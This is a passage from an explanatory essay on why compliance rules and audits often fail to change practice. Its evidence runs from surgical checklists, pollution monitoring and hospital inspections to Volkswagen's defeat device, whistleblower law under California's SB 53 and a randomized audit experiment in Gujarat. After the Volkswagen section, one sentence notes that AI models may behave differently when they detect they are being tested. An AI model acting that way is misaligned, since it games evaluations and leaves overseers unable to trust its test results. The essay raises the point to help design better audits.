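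The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so employers could also have lowered them by discouraging claims, but this probably explains little of the drop. Workers would presumably give up small claims first, which would raise the average cost of the rest. Instead, the average cost fell, because total costs fell proportionally more than the number of injuries.

The same researchers later studied a larger federal programme that selected workplaces for inspection by a true lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates between 2001 and 2010, most of them in manufacturing, transport and nursing homes. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports a smaller effect. Selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, or 4% fewer among those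 that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

That estimate is probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within the next three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost the government about $3,400. Even on the lower estimate, equivalent to 0.8 injuries per inspection, the government spent only about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented. This excludes what employers paid to fix the hazards.

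Inspections therefore seem to change working conditions modestly, even at dangerous workplaces. Short and Toffel found that companies with bad records were the least likely to keep their promises. A regulator with limited staff would do better to visit such companies than to collect commitments from them. AI inspections may not work as well. A safety inspector can see that a machine lacks a guard and order the employer to fit one, but an inspector walking through a claims department can't see which claims were wrongly refused.

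### Can prosecutors tell whether a programme works?

Under the US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors look beyond the documents of a company under investigation. They ask whether its compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and power to function, and works in practice. Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues (2024), in *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update*, explain that this fifth version of the guidance also covers risks from a company's use of AI.

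These are the right questions, and a company that had counted only course completions would struggle with the last one. But prosecutors may not be able to judge the answers, because they usually see a programme after it has failed at least once. Suppose one company's programme deterred 19 of the 20 employees who considered paying a bribe, while another company's programme failed to stop the only employee who was ever tempted. Prosecutors would find one bribe at each company and no trace of the 19 that the first programme prevented, so they could not tell which programme was better.

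Prosecutors must also rely largely on evidence that the company collected and its lawyers selected. Morgan Stanley's training records could not show whether Garth Peterson had listened. Better evidence would have to come from the company's own tests, such as a comparison of trained and untrained teams, but companies have legal reasons to avoid such tests.

The guidance could do some good even if prosecutors judge badly. A company that expects them to ask about practice has a reason to collect figures on behaviour before anything goes wrong, and its managers will see those figures too. The figures will help only if somebody in the company has enough power to act on them, which the department's question about resources covers.

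### Somebody with the authority to act

People tend to neglect a goal that everyone shares in favor of goals that a particular person is responsible for. At the insurer, a team leader is responsible for meeting the target of 100 claims a day, but nobody is responsible for the number of wrong refusals. The compliance department can buy another training course, but it can't lower the target.

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly tested whether assigning responsibility works better than training. They combined a survey of 708 private US workplaces with the employers' annual reports to the government on the race and sex of their staff from 1971 to 2002. They estimated how the make-up of management changed after an employer introduced each of seven diversity programmes, comparing every workplace with itself over time.

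Three of the programmes made someone responsible for results. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals and normally has an officer responsible for them. Some employers appointed full-time diversity staff, and others set up a committee drawn from different departments to find remedies and monitor progress. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' appraisals instead tried to change how individual managers think and behave. The table shows each group's share of management when employers adopted a programme, and the estimated share with the programme in place.

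| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Diversity ratings in appraisals | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |
| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |

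The small rise for black men after training could easily be chance. Committees did best overall, but fewer than 20% of the workplaces had one by 2002, while about 39% had diversity training.

The same training also had different effects depending on whether the employer had federal contracts. Among employers without them, the odds that a manager was a white woman fell by 9% after training, and the odds for black women fell by 11%. Among federal contractors, the odds rose by 11% for white women and 9% for black men. During the years of the study, federal affirmative action rules required contractors to give a staff member the authority and resources to carry out their affirmative action plan. Kalev and colleagues think this is probably why training worked better there.

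However, becoming a contractor, and so being subject to the rules, did not directly lead to general improvement. The odds that a manager was a white woman or a black man did rise by about 8% after the government reviewed a contractor's compliance, which happened to about a third of contractors. Authority inside the company and enforcement from outside therefore probably help each other, because managers find it harder to ignore an officer who can tell them that a federal review is coming.

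A company that sets up a committee may already have decided to promote more women, in which case the committee is only a sign of that decision. Kalev and colleagues checked whether management had begun to change two or three years before each programme, and also repeated the analysis using only companies that eventually adopted it. Neither check altered the results much, but a new chief executive who arrived in the same year as the committee could still explain both the committee and the promotions. The gains are also small in absolute terms. An increase of nearly 30% in black women's share of management means four more black women among every 1,000 managers. The government's job categories were too broad to show whether these women had real power or only the lowest management posts.

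Rating managers on diversity in their appraisals gave them a personal incentive to improve it, but black men's share of management fell afterwards. This is evidence against the simpler theory that managers respond to whatever their employer measures. Diversity staff and committees could examine hiring and promotion across the whole company, practices that an individual manager with a poor rating could not change.

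### Authority in AI companies

Companies that build AI have been creating similar posts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on areas such as fairness, privacy and safety in AI products. Studies from before 2023 typically describe lone enthusiasts who tested for bias on their own initiative. More recent studies describe specialist roles, steering committees, routine tests and internal audits.

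The new posts often come with little power. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and launching products. Specialists had too few colleagues, worked to deadlines set by product teams, and met resistance from leaders when their work would delay a launch. Some feared that lack of time was turning their reviews into box-ticking. A few companies have boards that review AI systems, but these often lack clear authority or a place in the development process. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, some organisations formally required fairness testing but assigned no one with the expertise to do it.

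Deng and colleagues recommend that companies give named people responsibility for results, along with staff, decision-making authority and a way to escalate concerns. This agrees with the diversity study, but the review can't show that it works, because most of the studies it covers relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who do this work have a reason to say they need more staff and influence, even if they are right. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but aren't detached from it. The review also has little evidence about the companies that safety-framework laws cover, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places that researchers still need to study.

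Even an unenforced law can strengthen these employees' position. According to the review, specialists often cite legal risk to persuade managers to pay for their work, and companies have created posts and policies because they expected a law. This resembles Bamberger and Mulligan's account of privacy officers. It also suggests that softening a law before it has had much effect can weaken the specialists' case. When the EU reworded its AI literacy duty, a training manager who wanted more than a generic course lost one of her better arguments.

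### Rules that suit the work

Even a powerful compliance officer needs other people to carry out the rules, and they will do so more carefully if the rules help them do their jobs. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) observed developers as they worked through the AI Act's requirements. Jarvers was responsible for AI governance at a start-up that makes training software for industry. Its products did not count as high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes reviewing 14 requirements he had extracted from the law. They discussed what they already did, what else they could do, and how much effort each step would take and how much it would help.

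Some requirements matched what the developers wanted anyway. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and the team had been planning a logging tool to trace errors that customers reported. The product already met other requirements, such as telling users they are dealing with AI, so the team only had to document this.

The developers expected technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management to take a lot of effort and have little impact. They called the benefit of the documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They already looked for risks when they tested and debugged their code, and thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors. Part of the problem with data governance was that they didn't know what the law required of a company that uses other firms' models and trains none of its own. Clearer guidance could solve that problem, but it wouldn't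 make developers care about a document they expect only an auditor to read.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage seriously with a requirement when they can see that it benefits users or themselves, and may treat it as box-ticking when it seems to benefit only inspectors. This is plausible, but it rests on a workshop with eight people at one company, run by one of their colleagues. The researchers followed up for eight weeks and report in detail on three of the resulting tasks. They can't say whether the documents the developers disliked would have turned out worse. After the workshop, seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time.

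A requirement can also be valuable even if developers dislike it. Debugging reveals only some risks, and a formal process might make developers consider others. Documents for auditors exist because outsiders can't simply trust a company's account of itself. If legislators kept only the rules that developers liked, they would lose much of what makes outside checks possible.

### The surgical checklist in a trial and under a mandate

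Medicine provides a rare case in which researchers measured outcomes for much the same procedure both with volunteers and after a government had pushed a whole health system to use it. The procedure is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. It confirms, for example, that it has the right patient, has given antibiotics and has counted the sponges.

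*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Each hospital first recorded its results without the checklist. A local leader then learned where the hospital was falling short, introduced the checklist and adapted it to how the staff worked.

In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared patient outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist.

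| | Eight-hospital trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Larger than chance would explain? | Yes | No |

Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third in the trial, but both barely changed in Ontario. Chance can't explain the difference. Given the margin of error, the checklist may have reduced the odds of death in Ontario by as much as 20%, but a reduction of almost half is very unlikely.

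One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without doing what it described. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in a commentary published with the study, and thought three months was too short for hospitals to learn to use a checklist properly. The reported rates are consistent with his view, because the hospitals supplied them and had an interest in looking compliant. If he is right, Ontario is a very large case of policy–practice decoupling.

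It is also possible that Ontario's teams used the checklist faithfully but had less to gain from it, because their patients were already less likely to die than those in the trial. In the trial's four richer hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But complications there fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, so a high starting standard can't explain everything. Part of the difference between the trial's complication results and Ontario's may come from how complications were recorded. Trained observers looked for them in the trial, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative data, which probably miss many of them.

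Or the trial may have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, and its staff knew researchers were watching them. Haynes and colleagues also tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. That is a real change in behaviour, but it seems rather small to have nearly halved deaths. Better teamwork might explain the rest, as Haynes and colleagues suggested, but so might other improvements the hospitals made at the same time.

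The trial probably overstated the checklist's benefits, and many Ontario teams probably also treated the checklist as a formality. The two studies can't show how much each contributed, because Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms. They also can't isolate the effect of fit with the work, since the trial hospitals also had committed leaders and data on their own failings. But they give good reason not to expect a mandate to reproduce the results of a successful trial. Ontario could more easily require hospitals to report on a checklist than require a surgeon to stop and listen to a nurse.

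### How the two AI duties compare

The table rates how far each AI duty supplies enforcement, authority and fit. An organisation can still change its practice where a rating is weak, because an employer can appoint a strong manager or design a good course without a law requiring it. The safety-framework column refers to California. Developers that also operate in the EU face stronger enforcement there.

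| | AI literacy duty | Safety-framework duty |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Weak. Authorities don't routinely check, the AI Act sets no fine for this duty, and customers can't see what staff know. | Weak to moderate. Outsiders can compare the framework with what a developer does, but only the Attorney General can sue, and $1 million is a small sum for these companies. |
| Authority inside the organisation | Weak. Nobody has to be responsible for results, and whoever buys the course may have no say over workloads. | Moderate. A developer must describe the internal governance that puts its framework into effect, but it decides who, if anyone, can stop a release. |
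| Fit with the work | Moderate. Employers must consider how their staff use AI, which favours training on the actual tool, but a generic course is cheaper and easier to buy. | Moderate. Developers can build the framework around tests they already run, so staff can follow it, but they can also rewrite any rule that gets in the way. |

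## What inspectors examine and when they come

Stronger enforcement changes little if inspectors can't detect the gap between paper and practice. In the cost model, inspectors who read documents found that gap one time in ten, while those who tested decisions found it eight times in ten. Those figures were illustrative, but an auditor can calculate a particular test's chance of finding the gap. That chance depends mostly on what the auditor examines and who knows about it beforehand.

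### Auditing the controls instead of the work

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't repeat everything a hospital does, so she checks whether the hospital has a system for controlling its own work. Power argued that auditors therefore tend to examine controls and their records more than the work itself. At the insurer, such an auditor would ask whether there is a procedure for checking refusals, who reviews it, and whether the last review is on file. All the answers could be satisfactory even if nobody had ever reopened a refused claim.

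Power identified two dangers in this. An organisation may keep its audited systems separate from its work, much as Meyer and Rowan described, or the audit may reshape the work because staff start to do whatever leaves a good record. Handlers who spend hours on a checklist that doesn't mention exclusions have the second problem.

Auditing controls can still be sensible. If the insurer reviewed its refusals honestly and competently every month, an auditor who confirmed this would learn more than she could by reworking a few dozen claims herself. But she may check the review only by reading its minutes.

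Power's book offers an argument and examples, so it can't establish how often audits fail. He later took a more favourable view in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), concluding that auditing does not inherently undermine the values it is supposed to protect and may even strengthen them. Research on hospitals gives this some support. In the 2021 review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, 15 studies linked accreditation to better results for patients, five found no such link, and none found overall harm. Some of these studies compared hospitals by how well they complied with accreditation standards, so good management may explain both the compliance and the better results.

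Auditors check policies, records and certificates in a *document audit*, and observe or test the work itself in a *practice audit*. Each type of audit can uncover problems the other misses.

| Problem at the insurer | Document audit | Practice audit |
|---|---|---|
| There is no policy or course | Finds it at once | May find only the results |
| Managers knew about the errors and did nothing | Can find it in emails and minutes | Usually misses it |
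| Handlers confirm checks they did not make | Misses it | Finds it through logs or planted errors |
| Handlers make the wrong checks | Finds it only if the auditor knows what is missing from the checklist | Finds it if the auditor knows the right decision |
| A serious error occurs very rarely | Misses it unless somebody recorded it | Needs a very large sample |

### Behaviour on the day of the inspection

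Testing the work doesn't help much if people work differently during the test. Air pollution monitoring is an unusually clear example, because satellites can measure the air on days when official monitors are off.

Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measure fine particles only once every six days to save money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the air should have been equally clean on monitored and unmonitored days.

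The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had approached the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, and the gap disappeared after a monitor was retired. Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. In a sample of 346 cities and metropolitan areas, local governments were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on monitored days.

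The satellite passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measured the whole column of air rather than just the air people breathe. Its readings are therefore a rough measure of pollution, but that doesn't explain why they would follow the EPA's calendar. The average effect is small, perhaps because few factories can cut their emissions for a single day. Claims handlers could change their habits for a day much more easily.

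Daily measurement would leave no unmonitored days to exploit. It would cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, based on EPA figures from 1993, or about $12 million more a year across the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule. Random dates would also make monitoring harder to anticipate, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because it is easier to administer. Even continuous monitoring can be undermined by whoever controls the equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that local governments shut them down when they expected bad air, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

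Surprise inspections prevent people from preparing, but staff can still change their behaviour once they notice the inspectors. US hospitals receive unannounced inspections from the Joint Commission, an accreditation body. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older and disabled patients on the public Medicare programme who were admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the first group and 7.21% of the second had died. Adjusting for differences between patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks.

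The margin of error runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Barnett and colleagues also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates showed a larger drop than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Major teaching hospitals had a bigger drop, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the infections, deaths from cardiac arrest or other safety measures they tracked. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggested that doctors may concentrate better when they feel observed. The improvement ended when the inspectors left. This could be a reason to inspect more often, but it also means that inspectors see a hospital at its best, so an auditor who wants to know what normally happens needs evidence from before anyone there knew about the visit.

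### A car that recognised the test

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that switched the emission controls fully on only during official tests. The vehicles met US emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

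Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These signals closely matched the official test procedure, which was public. The laboratory test was a practice audit, since it measured a real car's exhaust, but it failed because the software could detect it.

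A small independent project raised the first suspicions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable instruments on California routes with varied driving conditions. Two of the cars were also tested in the state regulator's laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. The team could therefore compare the same car's emissions in a laboratory test it recognised and a road test it did not.

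The university received about $69,000 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Regulators followed up on the results and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). It later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The EPA also announced that it would start screening cars for such devices, about seven years after the first cars with them had gone on sale.

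AI models may likewise behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good results on a recognisable test are weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

### How many cases an inspector needs

An inspector who looks at ordinary work still can't look at all of it. Suppose a share *g* of the insurer's refusals are wrong, and an auditor draws *n* refusals at random and reworks each one. The chance that a single refusal is sound is 1 − g. The chance that all of them are sound is (1 − g) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − g)^n. The chance of finding at least one wrong refusal is therefore

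1 − (1 − g)^n.

If 5% of refusals are wrong and the auditor draws 59, the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. A sample of 59 works about as well for a million refusals as for 10,000. For the same chance of finding an error, she would need 299 files if 1% of refusals were wrong, and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% were.

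The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong refusal she sees. If she recognises only half of them, g is effectively 2.5%, and 59 files give her a 78% chance of finding at least one. If she reads only the box where the handler confirmed checking the claim, she will find none, even if she goes through every file the company has.

It also assumes that she draws the files at random. An insurer that knows which refusals are wrong can hand over 59 sound ones, and her chance of finding an error again falls to zero. Even if the company doesn't know which are wrong, a manager who wants to show its typical good work may pick files from the most experienced team. If 1% of that team's refusals are wrong, her chance of finding an error drops from 95% to 45%. The auditor should therefore draw the sample herself from a complete list, and check the list against something the claims department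 doesn't control, such as the letters the company sent out.

A clean sample can also miss many wrong refusals. If all 59 sampled refusals are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all refusals are wrong. For an insurer that refuses 100,000 claims a year, that could still be about 5,000 wrongly refused claims.

### A full audit of the insurer

The insurer's records show that 98% of its handlers completed the AI course. An auditor could find out how well they catch the tool's mistakes by combining planted errors, system logs, interviews and outcome data. The results below are invented, but their margins of error are those that real results like these would have.

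**Planted errors.** The auditor writes 300 realistic claims and adds them to the normal workload, one for each of 300 randomly chosen handlers. The tool wrongly recommends refusal in 200 of them and rightly recommends it in the other 100. Staff know that the company uses test claims but not when they will arrive or what they look like. The system removes these claims before anyone sends a letter or a payment.

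Handlers reverse 82 of the 200 wrong refusals, or 41%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 200) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 34% and 48%. The gap between the recorded 98% and the observed 41% is 57 points, also with a margin of 7. The 98% adds no sampling error because it is a count of all 400 handlers.

A director who treated the completion rate as a measure of how well handlers catch errors would be off by 57 points, and still by 50 at the favourable end of the range. The gap is not the share of handlers who failed to learn, because the two percentages measure different things.

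Handlers also reverse four of the 100 correct refusals, so they are not simply rejecting whatever the tool recommends.

If handlers miss 59% of wrong refusals, planting four is enough to give the auditor a 97% chance of seeing at least one get through. But a good team would also miss one occasionally, so the auditor needs all 200 to tell an occasional lapse from a policy that hardly works.

**System logs.** The auditor asks for logs from the three months before staff heard about the audit and from the weeks after. Handlers opened the claim file for 47% of the refusals the tool recommended in the earlier period and 58% in the later one, while the policy requires 100%. The increase suggests handlers became more careful once they knew about the audit, so the 41% from the planted errors probably overstates how careful they normally are.

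The auditor interviews 20 handlers for 15 minutes each and asks them to work through a burst-pipe claim that the tool has refused. Fourteen know that the exclusion covers only gradual damage, and 17 say they rarely have time to check. Twenty people are a small sample, and employees have an obvious motive to blame their workload. Still, the answers suggest a longer course would be the wrong remedy, and the auditor could not have learned this from the planted errors or the logs.

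For outcome data, the auditor has experienced staff rework 400 real refusals from before the announcement without seeing the tool's recommendation. They find 36 wrong, or 9%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Counting complaints would have cost much less, but it would have missed the many policyholders who accept a wrong refusal because they don't know it is wrong.

| Test | Hours of work | Protection for people's data | How the company could game it |
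|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 300 | Report results by team, without names | Make the errors obvious, or warn handlers |
| System logs | 40 | Replace names with codes and use only the fields the audit needs | Tell handlers to open every file, whether or not they read it |
| Interviews | 20 | Keep individual answers from managers | Choose or coach the people the auditor meets |
| Reworked refusals | 300 | Hide policyholders' names and delete copies afterwards | Leave awkward claims off the list |

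The four tests take 660 hours. At €80 an hour they cost €52,800, compared with €1,280 for an auditor who spends two days reading policies and training records. The full audit still costs only about an eighth of the €400,000 a year that real compliance costs in the model. The insurer could also plant 50 errors instead of 200. This would double the margin of error to about 14 points, which is still small enough to show that 98% was a poor guide to performance.

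The GDPR protects the handlers as well as the policyholders, so the insurer has to tell its employees that it will analyse their logs. In some countries it may also have to consult employee representatives or reach agreement with them. The test can still work after a general announcement, as long as handlers can't recognise the planted claims. If the logs use codes instead of names, the auditor can still see whether a few people make most of the mistakes. Managers shouldn't use the planted errors to discipline anyone, because a single missed claim is weak evidence of how well a handler works.

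A company can game any one of these tests more easily than all of them together. If handlers open files without reading them, the logs improve but the share of planted errors they catch does not. If managers tell them to reverse more refusals, they will catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. It is harder to detect when a company makes the test claims too easy. In the hospital phishing experiment, the wording of the email changed the click rate far more than the training did, and an insurer could improve its score by planting absurd errors. The auditor should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes the tool has actually made, including the one with burst pipes.

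### What insiders can add

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. Suppose the tool also wrongly refuses claims for storm damage to garden walls, and such claims make up one refusal in 1,000. An auditor would need nearly 3,000 random files for a 95% chance of seeing one. A handler who has noticed the pattern can tell her to look at garden walls, and she will find the problem within an hour. Insiders may also know things that no sample of files contains, such as that managers quietly lowered the daily target for the week of the audit. Insiders can be mistaken or hold a grudge, but the auditor can check a specific tip.

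Inside information matters even more at AI developers, because outsiders can't see how a company tests unreleased models. Employees have had strong financial reasons to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

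California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the new rules fit with the state's general whistleblower law.

| What the person reports | Covered employees | Other employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
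| A breach of SB 53, such as ignoring the safety framework | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

According to the text published by FindLaw, covered employees can report problems to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to address them. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This gives the employee a substantial advantage, because an employer can nearly always name some other reason for a dismissal.

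Journalists and campaigners nevertheless criticised the final law. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts had covered contractors, board members and every employee. Legislators narrowed this coverage in the last weeks before the vote. They also removed a provision for outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. According to a spokesman for Senator Wiener quoted in the Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, the changes came out of talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. An analysis for the California State Assembly warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

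An employee who reports that her company skipped a test promised in its framework is reporting a breach of SB 53, even if nobody has been hurt. The newspaper therefore went too far when it suggested that the law protects people only after harm has occurred or when they predict a catastrophe. Its criticism is much stronger for dangers that break no law. In those cases, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and that it meets SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York's general law covers significant harm to a single person.

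Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, some would use them unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. But SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and within the company, where a trade secret is fairly safe, and not disclosures to the press, which weakens his argument. It would therefore have done little for Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to warn the public.

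Employees outside the safety teams are protected when they report that their company broke a commitment in its framework, but not when they report a danger the company never promised to prevent. A developer that replaces a specific commitment with a vague one therefore reduces what most of its staff can safely report. The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue of over $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

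Singer, Ziosi and colleagues rely on government bodies to verify what developers claim. Without compulsory outside audits, that verification depends heavily on people who have seen the tests. According to LawAI, developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. Some of these contractors are among the people best placed to notice a misleading result, but the law does not protect them if they report it.

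## Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

The contractors who test a developer's models also depend on that developer for their next contract, and a law against retaliation would not change that. Most auditors are in a similar position, because the organisation they examine usually chooses them, pays them and decides what they may see. Researchers in India changed this arrangement at some factories but not at others, so they could measure how much it matters.

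### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. A private audit firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

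But the factories hired and paid the auditors, and nobody involved trusted the results. A factory that chose its own auditor paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

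Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half of the factories for four changes:

- A lottery assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit.
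- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

If an auditor invents the readings for ten visits, the chance that the colleges will re-measure at least one of them is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10), even though each visit has only a 20% chance of a back-check.

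The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution levels in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit, and "dust" means solid particles in chimney gas.

| | Factory chose and paid its auditor | New system |
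|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than back-checks found a pollutant within its limit | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit for some very clean factories, which suggests that they often wrote down a plausible number without measuring anything.

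The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. It did not end them, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the colleges did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one, so more honest firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with the new system than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

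Truthful audits changed practice where someone was likely to act on them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when a reading was only slightly too high.

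### What the experiment can and cannot single out

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, but there are two clues. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and didn't jump in the comparison group. Auditors also became more accurate at comparison factories if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their readings there, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. Neither clue comes from random assignment, so there could be other explanations. For example, something else may have changed in the second year.

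Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win auditors business, which would work against the back-checks. Randomly assigned auditors would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part would have little evidence that it works on its own.

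They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Auditors in supply chains

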